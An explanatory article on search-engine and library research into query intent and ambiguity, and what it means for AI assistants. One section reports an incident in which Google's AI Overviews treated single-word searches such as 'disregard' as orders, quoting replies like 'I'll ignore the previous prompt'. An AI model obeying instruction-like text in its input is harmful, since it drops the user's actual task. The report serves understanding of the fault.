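# What search-engine research on query intent teaches about reading user requests

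## Why does a request say less than the person needs?

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that studies how to find the documents in a large collection that will help a particular person. One of its oldest difficulties is that people ask for things in very few words. Researchers call the words someone types or speaks to a search engine the query. The query expresses only part of the information need, which is what the person wants to know or do. The intent is the purpose behind one particular request. Designers of AI assistants, which use large language models to answer requests in conversation, now face much the same difficulty. In May 2026, the old and new forms of the problem appeared together on Google's search page.

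### The "disregard" fault

Google places AI Overviews, summaries that its Gemini models write from indexed web pages, at or near the top of its search results. They have over 2 billion monthly users, according to *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026), and have largely replaced the dictionary box that used to appear when someone searched for a single word. *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (Android Authority, 2026) reported that on 22 May 2026, people who searched for "disregard" got an overview that read "Understood! I'll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh" instead of a definition. Searches for "ignore", "forget", "remember", "start" and "finished" also caused trouble, and adding the word "definition" did not seem to help.

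MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026) reports that Google answered a search for "disregard" with "Understood. Message disregarded", and put the Merriam-Webster entry below a stretch of white space. The fault was intermittent. Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026) reports that the site's staff, searching in a private browsing window, got the proper definition once and an AI Overview the next time.

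Google said that day that AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and promised a fix. Engadget connected the fault with the AI-heavy redesign of search that Google had announced the same week, but Google told MacRumors that the two were unrelated. A month later Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained the cause in a podcast interview, summarised in PPC Land's *Liz Reid says paywalls kill traffic and AI Mode favors niche publishers* (2026). Google had been extending its definitions to many more words and languages, and a newly added word clashed with one that the AI treated as an order. Reid said the system "thought it was a command instead of a definition". Google had fixed the bug by the time of the interview, but a similar one remained in mid-June, when *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) described a Reddit user who had searched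 for "you mean a lot to me" and received a flirtatious reply from the overview.

The overview had followed the literal reading of the query, in which an English verb standing alone is an order. The intended reading, a request for the word's meaning, wasn't stated in the query. People expected a definition because search engines had been returning definitions for single words for years.

One MacRumors reader objected that nothing was really broken, because the chatbot did as it was told and the ordinary results still appeared further down. Another replied that this would be fine in a chatbot, but not on Google's home page, where people go to search. The second reader has the better argument, because what people mean by a word depends partly on where they type it.

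### From a query to a ranked list

An old-fashioned search engine could not have made this mistake, because it doesn't carry out instructions. Before anybody searches, the engine copies web pages and builds an index of the pages that contain each word. When a query arrives, the engine looks up its words in the index to find matching pages. It scores those pages on how well they fit the query and on signs of quality, such as links from other sites, then lists them in order of score. The person chooses from the list, so if the top result is about the wrong thing, a lower one may still be useful.

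The engine also keeps a query log, a record of queries, clicks and times. For example, it might show "jaguar" at 9:14:02, a click on a carmaker's site at 9:14:06, and "jaguar habitat" at 9:14:15. An analyst would probably be right to guess that this person meant the animal, but couldn't confirm it from the log, which contains only what the person did.

### Taylor's four levels of question

The gap between what people ask and what they need is older than search engines. In 1968 Robert Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, described how a question changes on its way from a person's head to the library desk. He divided this process into four levels, Q1 to Q4, which he treated as convenient points along a continuum. He gave no single example that runs through all four, so the right-hand column below uses an invented one about a woman whose elderly father has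 become muddled.

| Level | What Taylor meant by it | The daughter's version |
|---|---|---|
| Q1, the visceral need | The actual need, unexpressed; perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction | Visits to her father leave her uneasy |
| Q2, the conscious need | A description in the mind of an ill-defined area of indecision, probably rambling | He repeats himself, he has lost his keys twice, it has been worse since spring. Is it his age, or the new tablets, or is he lonely? |
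| Q3, the formalized need | A rational statement of the question in concrete terms | Could the bladder tablets he started in March be confusing him, and who should check? |
| Q4, the compromised need | The question recast to suit what the library's files can deliver | "Do you have a book on dementia?" |

Useful details can be lost in the last step, when a person rewords a need to fit what they think the system can provide. A woman whose father changed in March asks the library for a book on dementia because she thinks it will have one. Her request leaves out his tablets, which were the most useful fact she had. A librarian who gave her the best dementia book in the building would have given her exactly what she asked for, but might have sent her home worried about the wrong thing.

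In one of Taylor's real cases, a request for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned into work on a broad company proposal about commercial aviation. In another, someone who asked to verify that a certain place existed turned out to need information on rat repellents. Taylor noticed that people who do not know the librarian well tend to open with a confident, well-defined request, sometimes for one particular item. He thought they might be ashamed to show their ignorance. A confident, specific request is therefore weak evidence that the person has asked for the right thing.

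Taylor could not say how wide the gap between request and need usually is. He wrote that no quantitative data about the process existed, and he cited an earlier paper of his own and a 1961 paper by James Perry for the four levels. His new evidence came from unstructured taped interviews, each 60 to 90 minutes long, with librarians and information specialists in special libraries, whose clients tend to bring difficult questions and to be fussy about the answers. People in that job have more reason to remember the request for a directory address that grew into a search on molds than all the requests that were only for an address. The interviews are therefore good evidence that the gap exists and can be very wide, but they don't show how often it occurs.

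### The reference interview

Librarians address this problem with the reference interview, a short conversation in which they work back from the question to the need. In Taylor's terms, the librarian starts from Q4, recovers Q3 and if possible Q2, and then translates the result into new queries that suit the files. This last step matters because the visitor, unlike the librarian, usually does not know how the collection is organised.

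Taylor found five kinds of information that librarians try to collect, which he called filters: what the subject is, why the person wants the information, who the person is (including how much they already know), how the request maps onto the library's files, and what sort of answer the person will accept. He thought the "why" was probably the most critical, because people often "cannot define what they want, but they can discuss why they need it". The daughter cannot name the right book, but she can easily tell a librarian what made her think about dementia, and she is likely to mention the tablets within a sentence or two.

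Settling the subject of a request can take several questions, and good questions depend on knowing the possible answers. One of Taylor's librarians remembered a man who asked about "contact terminals". The librarian asked whether he meant the spring type used in jacks and plugs, then whether he meant soldered ones, before learning that he wanted the wrapped type. The librarian credited practical experience in radio engineering, without which there would have been no types to suggest.

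Libraries still train staff in this. *SPEC Kit 296*, published by the Association of Research Libraries, advises staff to check the request one last time before searching. Its sample question asks the visitor to confirm that they want articles Eleanor Roosevelt wrote for the *United Mine Workers Journal* during the Great Depression. A visitor who wanted articles *about* Roosevelt can then say so.

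All of this needs somebody who can reply. One of Taylor's librarians said of written requests, "The fact that they write the question doesn't help one bit," because writing brings no feedback. A search box collects the same kind of request. Taylor anticipated this problem and suggested that a program like ELIZA, an early conversation program, might ask users "What do you intend to do with this information?" He hoped that having to answer would force people to think about what they wanted. He expected the machine itself to get little from the reply, except perhaps a few extra search terms. An assistant in 2026 can use much more of the reply, so his question is now practical to ask.

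The librarians in Taylor's paper mention the interview's drawbacks less often than its successes. One of them recommended being "eternally suspicious" of what people first ask for. That is sound advice for the man with the aviation proposal, but tiresome for someone in a hurry who really does want last week's *Aviation Week*. Taylor used the word "command" for a request from someone who has already decided which item will satisfy them. He accepted that people sometimes know exactly what they want, but doubted that they also know how the library is organised.

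### What people cannot say because they do not know it

Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) argued in *ASK for Information Retrieval* that compromise explains only part of the gap between need and request, and that the rest would remain however much room people had to explain themselves. They described their idea as a restatement and perhaps an extension of Taylor's. In their account, an information need arises when a person recognises an anomaly in what they know about some topic or situation, which they called an anomalous state of knowledge, or ASK. The person generally cannot specify precisely what would resolve the anomaly, because that is what they are missing.

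Pages that would help the daughter may well discuss "anticholinergic" drugs, a class that includes several bladder tablets and can cause confusion in older people. She left that word out because she has never come across it, not to suit the library.

Belkin and colleagues used this to attack what they called the best-match principle, which the retrieval systems of the time relied on. A best-match system represents the request and each document as sets of terms, then returns the document whose set is closest to the request's. This assumes that people can specify what they require and that a request is the same kind of thing as the document that answers it. Belkin and colleagues thought neither assumption was tenable as a general rule. If a concept is missing from the request, documents about it rank low or never appear. And a document sets out what its author knows, while in a request the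 writer tries to describe what they don't know, so there is little reason to expect the two to look alike.

They proposed asking users for two or three paragraphs about the problem that had brought them to the system, instead of a specification. A program would turn this statement into a network of associated words and choose a retrieval method to suit the kind of gap it found. It would then show the user a text, briefly explain why it had chosen it, and ask whether the text suited the problem and whether the need had changed. The program would use the answers in the next round.

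In their design study, only two of thirty-five subjects had states of knowledge for which best-match retrieval seemed "intuitively appropriate". That figure is striking but uncertain, because it rests on the researchers' judgement of the networks. They did not test the retrieval methods or the dialogue, so the study doesn't show whether the alternative would have found better documents. They also granted that people can sometimes specify exactly what they want. Search engines have improved since then, and many can now match on meaning as well as on shared words. A query about an old man's confusion now has a fair chance of reaching the right page, but only if it mentions his new pills.

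People now seem to include more in their requests. Reid described keyword search as a translation task, in which users had to put their thoughts into terms a machine could parse. This is very nearly Taylor's step from Q3 to Q4. PPC Land reported that queries in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, average three times the length of traditional ones, and Reid said that users now write "I" and describe their situation. Such requests start to resemble the problem statement that Belkin and colleagues wanted in 1982. Assistants should therefore lose less information to compromise than search engines did. But ignorance can still leave gaps, because a person can write three paragraphs and omit the fact that decides the answer without knowing that it matters.

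### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

A request can say too little in two ways, which call for different handling. One is ambiguity, when a request has two or more distinct meanings. "Jaguar" may mean the animal or the car, and a page about the car won't help someone who wanted the animal.

An underspecified request has one meaning but leaves out details on which the answer depends. Search researchers call such a request "faceted". Le Moyne College Library's *Reference Interview*, a training guide for staff, gives the example of a visitor who asks about citation styles. Staff understand the phrase, but one visitor needs only the guide to APA (American Psychological Association) style, while another needs help formatting a list of citations. A wrong guess about such a request is often still partly useful, since the second visitor can get some use out of the guide.

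The boundary is not always sharp, and some requests fall outside both groups because they are perfectly clear and rest on a mistake.

An assistant that receives a short request can follow it literally, act on the purpose it infers, or ask. Suppose the daughter types "list the symptoms of dementia". A literal answer is quick and respects her request, but it leaves out the tablets. An assistant that guesses at her purpose might add that a new medicine can also cause confusion in an older person and that a pharmacist could check. That would be valuable to her but irrelevant to a nursing student revising for an exam, who might have typed the same words. Asking what prompted the question would tell the two apart, but it would delay the student unnecessarily. A wrong guess matters more when the assistant can also edit files, send messages or buy things, because somebody may have to undo what it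 did.

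## What kinds of intent lie behind requests, and can a system recognise them?

The daughter and the nursing student who both type "list the symptoms of dementia" want the answer for different purposes. Researchers have sorted requests by purpose since the early 2000s, because different purposes call for different results. Somebody who types an airline's name usually wants its website, so even good articles about the airline's history would not help.

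### Broder's three classes

In *A taxonomy of web search* (2002), Andrei Broder argued that people often search the web for reasons other than a lack of information, contrary to what textbooks of the time assumed. He divided queries into three classes, and most later schemes build on his.

A person who types a navigational query wants to reach a particular site that they have visited before or assume exists. His examples include "Greyhound Bus", "compaq" and "Don Knuth", a computer scientist with a home page. Such a query usually has one right result. For "haaretz", an Israeli newspaper, a page listing Israeli newspapers might do because it links to the paper's site, but the site itself is a better answer.

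With an informational query, the person wants to learn something from one or more pages and expects only to read them. Some of these queries are narrow ("Scoville heat units") and others are very broad ("cars").

Someone who makes a transactional query wants a site where they can do something further, such as shop, download a file or consult a database. Broder thought the results of such queries were very hard to evaluate by the usual methods, because a search engine usually has no information about what a shopper cares about, such as the price or the speed of the service.

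Broder then tried to measure how common each class was. Between 26 June and 3 November 2001, a pop-up window asked randomly chosen AltaVista users about the search they had just made. About 10% responded, which gave 3,190 valid returns, and 24.5% of those said they had a specific site in mind. Broder couldn't find a simple question to separate transactional from informational searches, so he read 200 of the queries alongside the users' explanations and estimated that about 36% of searches were transactional and 39% informational.

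For the second measurement, he drew 1,000 random queries from a day's log, removed those that were sexual or not in English, and read the first 400 of the rest. He judged 20% navigational, 48% informational and 30% transactional. He did not account for the remaining 2%, which is odd because he labelled a query "informational" if it fitted neither of the other classes.

Both measurements have weaknesses. People chose whether to answer the pop-up survey, and their choice evidently depended on what they were looking for, since sexual queries made up under 1% of the survey and about 12% of the log. The log avoids this bias but doesn't record anyone's intent. Broder called inferring intent from a query "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess", and warned that even his own examples might have other explanations. Someone who typed "compaq" in 2001 may have wanted the company's website,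 reviews of its laptops, or its share price.

### Why later studies found such different shares

Rose and Levinson refined the scheme in 2004. They divided informational queries by the kind of answer the person expects: a specific fact, everything about a topic, advice, a list of candidates, or where to find a real-world product or service. They also replaced "transactional" with "resource", for queries where the person wants to obtain, download or interact with something other than information. In *Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries* (2008), Jansen, Booth and Spink adopted most of these subdivisions and illustrated them with real queries, such as "what to serve with roast pork tenderloin" for advice and "things to do in hollywood ca" for a list.

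The finer categories are useful because "informational" covers requests that need quite different answers. An encyclopedia entry on pork, for example, won't help someone who wants ideas for a side dish.

Jansen and colleagues also wrote a program to classify queries automatically, and ran it on about 1.5 million queries that 534,507 users had sent to the search engine Dogpile on 6 May 2005. It labelled 80.6% of them informational. That is far above Broder's estimates, and other studies found different shares again. The table includes several studies that Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach (2012) compared or carried out in *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries*.

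| Queries | Informational | Navigational | Transactional or resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| AltaVista survey, 2001 | about 39% | 24.5% | about 36% |
| AltaVista log, published 2002 | 48% | 20% | 30% |
| AltaVista sessions (Rose and Levinson), published 2004 | 61–63% | 11–15% | 21–27% |
| Dogpile log, May 2005, classified by program | 80.6% | 10.2% | 9.2% |
| The same log, adjusted for the program's errors | about 65% | about 15% | about 20% |
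| Three German search engines, published 2006 | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| T-Online, a German portal, 2007 queries | 22% | 27–42% | 11–39% |

Some of the variation comes from definitions. A search for song lyrics looks informational under Broder's definition, because the person only needs to read the page, but Jansen and colleagues put lyrics, recipes and images under transactional. Lewandowski and colleagues counted looking at pictures as informational and downloading them as transactional. Even a single dataset can yield different numbers. Broder estimated from his survey that 39% of queries were informational, but Jansen and colleagues cite the figure as approximately 73%, apparently because they counted every query that wasn't navigational.

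The choice of queries also affects how common each intent appears. The fifteen most frequent queries in a 2002 AltaVista log, including "google", "yahoo" and "ebay", all looked navigational, so a study that concentrates on popular queries will find more navigational intent than one that includes rare ones. Rose and Levinson looked only at the first query in each session, which may also have raised the navigational and transactional shares.

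Jansen and colleagues checked 400 of the program's labels by hand and found that 74% were right. The program had wrongly labelled 47 transactional and 38 navigational queries as informational, but had put only 17 informational queries in the other two classes. If the same error rates held across the whole log, the true shares would be nearer 65% informational, 15% navigational and 20% transactional, which is close to what Rose and Levinson had found. The reported informational share of 80% is therefore partly due to the program, like Broder, labelling queries informational when they fit neither of the other classes.

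The adjusted shares also make the 74% accuracy less impressive, because a program that labelled every query "informational" would have been right about 65% of the time.

Lewandowski and colleagues tested most directly how much the method matters, by applying several methods to the same queries. Two crowd workers labelled each of 49,919 queries from T-Online and could assign more than one class. The ranges in the table run from queries where both workers chose a class to queries where at least one did. The researchers then invited people who were typing those queries to say what they wanted, and 549 took part. Workers judged between 68% and 80% of these searchers' queries to be navigational, but only 35% of the searchers said they were looking for a specific site. The worker and the searcher chose exactly the same set of labels for only 11% of queries.

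The searchers' answers were also poor evidence, so the disagreement doesn't prove that outsiders can't tell what searchers want. About three quarters of the answers failed at least one plausibility check, for example because somebody had typed "facebook.com" and then denied having a particular website in mind. Many people probably clicked through the questions without reading them, or didn't understand the categories. Removing the least plausible answers brought the two navigational figures much closer, to 56% and 63%. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because the checks were partly meant to remove people who hadn't marked an obvious site name as navigational. On informational queries the two groups remained far apart, at 39% and 17%.

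These percentages don't reliably show what people want from search, and certainly not what they want from an assistant in 2026. The studies still support the qualitative finding that people search for purposes other than reading about a topic, often enough that a search engine has to allow for it.

### How a classifier assigns an intent

The program that Jansen and colleagues wrote applied rules in a fixed order. It first checked a query for signs of navigation: a company's or person's name, a domain suffix such as ".com", a length of one or two words, or a user who looked only at the first page of results. If the query matched, the program labelled it navigational. Otherwise it looked for signs of a transaction, such as the words "buy", "download" or "lyrics", a file extension, or a search in the image or video collection. It labelled the remaining queries informational. It also treated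 question words, longer phrases and repeated searches in one session as signs of an informational query.

Under these rules, "capitalone" is navigational, "buy table clocks" is transactional and "child labor law" is informational. "Oreo" is harder to classify. The researchers labelled it navigational by hand, assuming that the person wanted the biscuit's website, but conceded that they might have wanted information. They estimated that about a quarter of queries were like this, and recommended that classifiers give such queries a probability for each intent instead of a single label.

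A second approach looks at what people clicked rather than the words they typed. Lee, Liu and Cho (2005), in *Automatic Identification of User Goals in Web Search*, reasoned that most people who type a navigational query click the same result. Their method sorts the results for a query from most clicked to least and calculates each one's share of the clicks. For "pubmed", a database of medical papers, 88% of clicks went to one result. For "hidden markov model", a statistical technique, the clicks were much more evenly spread, as one would expect from people reading several sources on a topic. Lee, Liu and Cho also used links on other websites. If most links with the text "bestbuy" lead to the retailer's own site, the query "bestbuy" is probably navigational.

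Each clue alone gave about 80% accuracy and the two together gave 90%, but those figures depended on leaving out the hard cases. Lee and colleagues had asked 28 computer science graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles what they would want from each of 50 popular queries. For 23 of the queries there was no clear majority, with between 20% and 80% of the students having an informational goal. Most of the 23 were names of people or software. For "Alan Kay", a computer scientist who had recently won the Turing Award, the students were evenly split between wanting his home page and wanting to read about him more widely. Lee and colleagues set aside all 20 queries about people and software, and relied mainly on the other 30 to evaluate the method. Jansen and colleagues put the success rate over all 50 queries at 54%, which equals 27 correct answers if every excluded query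 counts as a failure.

Clicks are a good guide to intent for queries where people agree on what they want. In the T-Online data, when at least 90% of clicks went to the top result, both crowd workers had called the query navigational in 81% of cases, and neither had in fewer than 5%. But the method needs many clicks per query. Lewandowski and colleagues used only queries with at least 100 clicks, which eliminated half their sample, and an assistant rarely receives the same long request a hundred times. Clicks for "Alan Kay" can show that people want different things from the same query, and later researchers turned such disagreement into measures of ambiguity. The clicks can't show which of those things the current user wants.

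Language models remove the need for both word lists and click histories. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 24,000 conversations with search-equipped assistants between March and May 2025 and labelled them all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They defined their intent categories, then adjusted the model's instructions by hand, using 100 example requests, until its labels looked right. The model assigned each request the category that fitted best, with a secondary label if the request was ambiguous or had several purposes. The researchers then compared its labels with human ones on 150 requests in several languages.

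The score for that comparison was a Cohen's kappa of 0.812. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance agreement were 20%, a kappa of 0.812 would mean the model and the human agreed on about 85% of requests.

A cheaper method is to train a small model on labels that people have already written. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) trained ModernBERT, a compact language model, this way and used it to classify more than 1.8 million requests sent to chatbots between 2023 and 2025. They trained separate classifiers for broad intent, sensitive domains such as health, and whether a question needs a checkable fact or some analysis. The classifiers scored between 0.81 and 0.83 on macro-F1, a measure from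 0 to 1 that gives rare and common categories equal weight.

These results look much better than the 2008 ones, partly because the requests are longer, averaging 57 words in Search Arena. But the model's labels are still compared with a human reader's, so a high kappa shows that the model interprets a request much as another reader would, and both could be wrong about what the user meant. Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge that only the user knows the hidden intent behind a prompt, and nobody has repeated the T-Online comparison on their conversations to find out how often users would disagree with the labels.

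### Categories for conversations

Search Arena's nine categories are factual lookup, information synthesis, analysis, recommendation, explanation, creative generation, guidance, text processing and "other". None matches Broder's navigational class, which had seemed distinctive of the web. Factual lookup, which many tests of search-equipped assistants concentrate on, accounted for 19.3% of requests.

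The *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) also covers things people do in a conversation that they never did in a search box. It draws on 1,193 public conversations with chatbots and sorts requests into 57 types, grouped into 14 strategies and six broad modes. Four of the modes are about getting something done: seeking information, processing it, getting guidance through a procedure, and creating content. The other two are social interaction and "meta-conversation", in which people manage the exchange itself, for instance by telling the assistant to adopt a persona or complaining about its last answer.

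That last mode matters because a message such as "that's too formal" has no topic a search engine could look up. An assistant that treated it as a question about formality would make much the same mistake as Google's overview did with "disregard", but in the opposite direction. Shelby and colleagues classify only what the user observably asks for, and accept that very different motives can lie behind the same action.

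The most useful of the new schemes for classifying motives comes from Kilian and Elsweiler (2026), *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions*. They interviewed eight information clerks at Munich Airport, who had more than 120 years of experience between them, and extracted 720 questions that travellers had asked. They sorted these questions into 20 main categories and 86 subcategories by the role the answer plays in the traveller's task. A traveller who asks "Am I allowed to bring my inhaler on the plane?" wants to know a rule. Others want to know what resources are available, what constraints they face (such as how much time they have), how to do something, or what the clerk would recommend.

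These distinctions matter in practice. A hungry traveller who wants a recommendation, one clerk explained, does not want to see the menu of every restaurant in the building, though a traveller who asks what the options are expects the full list. Some travellers don't ask a question at all. A competent clerk would treat the statement "I missed my flight" as a request for help.

The clerks also said that wording alone doesn't show what a traveller needs. A caller who asks where the post office is will be satisfied to hear that it is in the arrivals hall of Terminal 2, but someone who asks at the counter needs directions. When Kilian and Elsweiler asked an outside assessor to sort 147 of the questions into the 20 main categories, agreement was high (kappa = 0.84), but they had to tell the assessor the task behind each question.

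The scheme has limits. The interviews date from the winter of 2016–17, the questions come from the clerks' recollections, and airports may impose unusually many rules. The researchers also left out requests for a service, such as cancelling a hotel booking, which people now make to agents.

### How well do language models recognise intent?

Matching a team's own labels is a fairly easy test. *IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) is a much harder one that combines 49 existing datasets from 12 domains. Some contain everyday requests to book a flight or query a bank charge. Others test whether a system can identify why a scientist cited a paper, or what a news article is meant to persuade its readers of.

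Yin and colleagues first rewrote roughly 2,000 terse labels as full statements, so that "uses", a label for citations, became an intent to use data or methods from the cited paper. Then they turned every item into a multiple-choice question with up to ten options. The wrong options came at random from the other intents in the same dataset. They scored answers by F1, which combines precision (how many of the chosen options are right) with recall (how many of the right options were chosen):

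F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that chooses two options when only one is correct has a precision of one half and a recall of one, so it scores two thirds for that question.

Yin and colleagues tested 20 models in spring 2026. On the main set of 12,909 questions, every model scored below 60%. On a harder "Gem Set" of 470, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 16.6% and GPT-5.4 11.7%. Seventeen of the 20 models scored below the 15.2% expected from random guessing. Yin and colleagues estimated human performance at about 81%.

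The Gem Set scores mean less than they seem to, because the researchers built the set from questions that all the open models had got wrong on their first attempt. Those models were bound to do badly on it. Selecting questions this way picks out hard ones, but also any with a wrong label or two defensible answers. On such questions, a strong model can score below chance by choosing the sensible answer, while random guesses sometimes match the official one. No group of people took the test, either. The 81% human score is an estimate based on human scores and agreement rates reported for the original datasets, so it doesn't describe how people would perform on 470 questions chosen for their difficulty.

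The main set is better evidence of a real weakness, but the kind of weakness is unclear. After Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on questions from the same datasets, its score rose from 38% to 71%, higher than any of the much larger commercial models. But when they left one domain out of the training and tested the model on that domain, half of the twelve domains improved by only about two points or less, including the smart-assistant domain, which gained 1.5. Gains on the Gem Set were larger, between 2 and 13 points, but started from very low scores. Yin and colleagues interpret these results as strong generalisation, but the small gains on the main set suggest that the model mostly learned how each dataset's makers liked to apply their labels, rather than how to understand people better.

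Kunievsky (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, avoids the labels by giving a model several wordings of the same request, along with requests that have different intents, and seeing what makes its answers change. If the model understands what people want, most of the variation in its answers should come from differences in intent, and little from differences in phrasing. Among five Llama and Gemma models, larger ones usually did better, but often only modestly. All five are well behind the models people use now, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores. The method can't detect every misreading, because people with different intents can phrase a request the same way, as the daughter and the student do.

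### Does the class settle which reading to follow?

Knowing the class of a request does help in choosing the form of the answer. In Search Arena, responses to factual lookups averaged 168 words, against 393 for analysis and 423 for creative writing. Across all requests, users tended to prefer longer responses, but that tendency was less than half as strong for factual lookups. This is only a correlation, though it fits the common-sense view that someone who asks for a date wants a short answer.

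Choosing between a literal and an intended reading is a separate problem. The table shows how "list the symptoms of dementia" might be classified for each of the two people who typed it.

| Scheme | The nursing student | The daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Broder | Informational | Informational |
| Rose and Levinson | Informational, a specific question | Informational, a specific question |
| Miroyan and colleagues | Factual lookup | Factual lookup |
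| Shelby and colleagues | Information seeking | Information seeking |
| Ceron and colleagues | Information seeking, health, factual | Information seeking, health, factual |
| Kilian and Elsweiler | An explanation | A way to handle a problem |

Five of the six schemes put both requests in the same class, and all five labels are reasonable. An assistant using them would give a short, accurate list, which is what the student needs, but would have no reason to mention the father's new tablets. The airport scheme separates the two people, but only because whoever fills in the table already knows why each is asking.

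Intent classes can resolve an ambiguous request when its two readings belong to different classes. A correct label would have been enough to prevent Google's mistake with "disregard", but the word fits both classes, so the label would have had to come from the setting.

The Munich clerks use the same sort of evidence to decide whether "Where is the post office?" calls for a terminal or for directions. They know whether the traveller is on the telephone or standing in front of them. An assistant that receives the daughter's five words has no such clue unless she mentioned her father earlier.

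## How many requests are ambiguous, and how can a system tell?

A system has to notice that a request is ambiguous before it can choose between readings. Since the early 2000s, search researchers have tried to measure how many queries are ambiguous and to find signs that a program could use to recognise them. Their estimates range from under 10% to over 50%, mostly because they counted different things. Some of the best signs they found depend on clicks, which an assistant rarely gets.

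### Judging a query by its meaning

*Identifying ambiguous queries in web search* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2007) sorts queries into three types. An ambiguous query has more than one meaning, such as "java" or "apple". A broad query has one meaning but covers several subtopics, any of which the person might want. Later researchers called similar queries faceted or underspecified. A clear query has one meaning and a narrow topic.

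Researchers trained a program to separate ambiguous queries from the rest, using queries that people had labelled by hand. The program classified about 87% of the labelled queries correctly. The researchers then ran it on a real search log and estimated that about 16% of queries were ambiguous.

That estimate is unreliable because the program's 13% error rate is nearly as large as the share it estimated. If the program made mistakes equally often on ambiguous and unambiguous queries, it would flag about 16% of the log even if only 4% were really ambiguous, and most of those flags would be wrong. If it tended to miss ambiguous queries instead, the true share would be above 16%.

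Sanderson (2008), in *Ambiguous queries*, argued that earlier research had barely explored the ambiguous names and phrases that ordinary dictionaries leave out but Wikipedia lists on its disambiguation pages, which link to all the articles that could share a title. "Michael Jordan", for example, can mean the basketball player or the computer scientist. Sanderson found that such terms were common in queries and more ambiguous than other types of word.

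Researchers had overlooked the problem partly because the test collections they used to evaluate search engines lacked ambiguous queries. A test collection is a fixed set of documents and queries, with human judgements of which documents are relevant. When Sanderson built a collection that included ambiguous queries, conventional systems handled them badly, and accepted ideas about how to improve search no longer held.

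### Judging a query by what people click

People who label queries may think of meanings that hardly any searcher wants. Click entropy avoids this by measuring how widely clicks for one query are spread over different results:

H(q) = −Σ p(u|q) log₂ p(u|q)

Here p(u|q) is the share of clicks for query q that went to page u, and the sum covers every clicked page. If everyone clicks the same page, the entropy is 0. If one page gets 50% of the clicks and two others get 25% each, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular pages that would produce the same entropy, which is more intuitive. For 1.5 bits, that is about 2.8 pages.

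*Multiple Approaches to Analysing Query Diversity* (Clough, Sanderson and colleagues, 2009) tested whether a word's number of senses predicts its click entropy. The researchers used a Microsoft Live Search log with 14.9 million entries from one month in 2006. They calculated entropy only for queries that appeared at least 50 times, in at least two sessions, with more than five clicks, which left 14,909 of the log's 6.62 million distinct queries.

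They looked these queries up in WordNet, a database of English words and their senses, and in Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. WordNet listed 1,592 of them as ambiguous and Wikipedia listed 2,452. The correlation between the number of senses and the clicks was close to zero, at −0.02 for WordNet and 0.07 for Wikipedia, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship.

Textbook examples of ambiguity did not stand out either. "Bank" had an entropy of 1.68 bits, equivalent to an even split between about three pages, and "jaguar" had 2.73 bits, equivalent to six or seven. Clough and colleagues described both as low. They also described "java" as low, at 3.73 bits, although elsewhere in the paper they used a cut-off of 3 for high entropy.

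A dictionary lists a word's senses without regard to how often searchers want each one, so a word with many senses can still have one usual meaning. Most people who search for "bank" presumably want the kind that holds their money, and very few want the side of a river. If a word has ten senses, with one page for each, and 91% of people want the first sense while 1% want each of the others, the entropy is only 0.72 bits. A word with two equally popular senses has an entropy of 1 bit and is harder for a search engine to interpret, since any single guess is wrong half the time.

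High entropy doesn't prove ambiguity, because it measures how clicks are spread across pages, not meanings. The clicks for "jaguar" could have gone to six pages about the car, or to a mix of pages about cars and cats. Among the 1,202 queries with a dominant sense in Wikipedia, those with longer articles tended to have higher click entropy (r = 0.23). Clough and colleagues took article length as a rough sign of a topic's breadth, so breadth may spread clicks more than multiple meanings do. The correlation is weak, but it is larger than either of the correlations for the number of senses.

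Clough and colleagues also looked for queries that people quickly reworded, meaning two queries within a minute that shared at least one word. Combining this with click entropy at several thresholds, they estimated that at least 9.5% to 16.2% of queries could benefit from a varied list of results. At most 2.4% of queries showed both signs. Either each sign is present in ambiguous queries that lack the other, or one of them often reflects something else, such as spelling corrections.

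The top of that range matches the 16% that Song and colleagues reported, but the two studies don't confirm each other because they measure different things. A query like "bank" has several meanings but concentrated clicks, so it could count toward Song's 16% and not toward the click-based range. A broad query with a single meaning could draw scattered clicks and count only toward the range.

### Why AmbigQA found ambiguity in half of all questions

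Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) reported a much higher share in *AmbigQA*. They paid crowd workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and that Wikipedia could answer. In the development set, where two workers searched separately and another reviewed their answers, 51% of questions had more than one answer. The figure was 56% in the test set, which contains more difficult questions, and 47% in the training set, where only one worker searched.

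People often cannot know that their question has more than one answer. "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" has two possible answers because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. In a sample of 100 items, references to events were the most common source of ambiguity, at 39%. One question asked when two characters in *Grey's Anatomy* get married, which they do informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. In only 23% was it unclear which person or thing the question meant, as with Clay Matthews, a name shared by two American footballers. Many of the rest are better described as underspecified, because their meaning is clear and only a detail is missing.

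| Study | Requests | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | A search log, published 2007 | Queries estimated to have several meanings | about 16% |
| Clough and colleagues | A Microsoft search log, 2006 | Queries with widely spread clicks or quick rewordings | 9.5–16.2% |
| Min and colleagues | Google questions that Wikipedia can answer, published 2020 | Questions with several plausible answers | 47–56% |

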